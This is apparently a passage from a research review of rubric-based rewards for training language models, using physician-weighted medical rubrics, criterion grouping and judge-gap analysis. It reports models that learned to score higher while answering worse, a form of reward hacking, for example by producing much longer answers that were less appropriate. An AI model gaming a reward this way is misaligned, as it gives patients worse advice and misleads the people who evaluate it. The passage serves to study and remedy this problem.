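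Grouping also changes what experts' points can affect. Suppose the chest-tightness rubric has one group for the immediate advice (seeing a doctor the same day, not blaming the muscles) and one for supporting detail (warning signs, a question about medicines and heart trouble). The first group is worth 18 points to physician A and 13 to physician B, and the second is worth 10 to both.

| Answer | A, sum | B, sum | A, grouped | B, grouped |
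|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (advice and warning signs) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Y (everything, plus false reassurance) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Z (advice only) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The two physicians disagree about whether X or Y is better when the points are summed, but both rank Y last when the criteria are grouped. With grouping, X also no longer beats Z, because the warning signs earn no points without the question.

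But the result now depends on how the criteria are grouped instead of on their points. If the same-day advice is grouped with the warning signs, and the question with the false reassurance, X and Y tie and Z scores zero, again for both physicians. A language model did the grouping in these experiments, and two physicians could easily group the same list differently.

ProRubric only partly solves the problem. Points still add up across groups, so a model can make up for failing one group of criteria by meeting another. After training with ProRubric, the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000, and still scored well below the untrained model's on appropriateness. Two judges also compared answers without seeing a rubric. One preferred the ProRubric model to the untrained model in about two-thirds of the cases where it chose a winner, while the other preferred the untrained model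 in 80%.

Putting every criterion into a single group gave the same appropriateness (36.9) but lower coverage (33.5). Each answer then received only one all-or-nothing verdict. In about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers, every answer got the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from those sets. A strict rule about essential criteria therefore works only if some of the sampled answers satisfy it.

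The single rating did about as well as ProRubric without any rewriting, which matches what Gunjal and colleagues found. A judge that reads the whole rubric can detect that an answer buries its main advice, even if no criterion covers this problem. But the judge also determines how much each criterion counts, so an expert's choice of 10 points instead of 5 may not change the reward.

Two further results suggest that the damage depends on how strongly training optimizes the summed score and on what the criteria require. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 in a model trained to imitate RubricHub's released answers, each the highest-scoring of six attempts under its rubric. Training on answers selected by rubric score therefore didn't cause the harm that optimizing the score directly did. In creative and practical writing, training on summed rubrics increased appropriateness by 16 points, while medicine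 had the worst result of the four fields tested.

Another way to prevent compensation is to make some criteria depend on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a method by Lv and colleagues that marks some criteria as prerequisites and withholds credit for later ones if the prerequisites aren't met. Experts would then have to decide which criteria come first, and they may agree on that more easily than on a number of points. But this wouldn't settle every dispute. X, Y and Z all advise seeing a doctor the same day, so making that advice a prerequisite would leave physicians A and B as far apart as before.

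### When equal weights have unequal effects

Even if experts agree on how many points each criterion gets, the judge can change how much each one counts. Fan and colleagues showed that a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. If the judge can only mark a criterion as met or not met, the gap is the share of answers it marks as met among those that meet the criterion, minus the same share among those that don't, so a perfect judge has a gap of 1.

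They measured these gaps for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on a dataset with known correct verdicts. The average gap was 0.71, but the standard deviation was 0.37, so some criteria had far more influence than others with the same weight. Part of that variation is probably due to chance, because they calculated each gap from a small set of answers.

As a result, a model trained on physician A's rubric could learn physician B's preference. Physician A takes 8 points off for the false reassurance and gives 4 for the question about medicines, so X should score higher than Y. Suppose the judge has a gap of 0.4 for the reassurance, because it often misses the fault, and 0.9 for the question. The effective points are then 3.2 and 3.6, so on average Y scores slightly higher than X, which matches physician B's preference.

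To find out when this causes errors, Fan and colleagues split the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts:

- the difference expected if every criterion had the average gap;
- an adjustment for the criteria with larger or smaller gaps;
- the remaining noise in the judge's scores.

For example, suppose an equally weighted rubric has three criteria with gaps of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. One answer meets the first two criteria and another meets only the third. If every criterion had the average gap, the first answer would lead by 0.19, but the adjustment is −0.22, so that answer ends up slightly behind despite meeting more criteria. In the reported data, the judge ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the adjustment favoured the better answer, but only 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

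Making all the gaps equal lowered accuracy in the test described earlier, partly because dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise. Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one criterion can contribute. For each set of answers, they estimate a typical low score and a typical high score, then cut off anything beyond them. Among the methods they compared, this one produced the best rankings and, when used as a training reward, the best result on a writing benchmark. But it works on scores that express the judge's degree of confidence, so it would do little for HealthBench's yes-or-no verdicts.

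### The comparison nobody has reported

None of these five papers reports training the same model on two experts' points for the same criteria, or on randomly changed points. The closest experiments are the runs without labels, those with tripled critical criteria and those with GPT-4.1's comparisons, but each applies one rule to every rubric. Two physicians would differ in less regular ways, with one giving medication history more points than the other in one conversation and fewer in the next.

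Irregular differences might matter less than the example of physicians A and B suggests. A model learns habits from thousands of prompts, so it could average out disagreements that go in different directions. HealthBench's 262 physicians already provide a mix of such disagreements. But consistent differences wouldn't average out. If one physician always gave small penalties for false reassurance, a model trained only on that physician's rubrics could well learn to give false reassurance more often.

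Random changes to the points would be easier to test than real disagreements between experts, because they don't require a second set of expert points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mentions a related technique, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out criteria at random during training to reduce reward hacking. Leaving out a criterion is like setting its points to zero, which is a bigger change than most expert disagreements. But if the program leaves out a new random set of criteria each time, the changes tend to even out. An expert's points for a prompt stay the same throughout training, so expert disagreements could have different effects from random omissions.

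A direct test would need two physicians to set points separately for the same few thousand rubrics, and several training runs on each physician's points. Repeated runs are needed because the scores of two models trained on the same rewards already differ by a point or two. The researchers would also have to score every model with both physicians' points, since each model would probably score higher with the points it was trained on.
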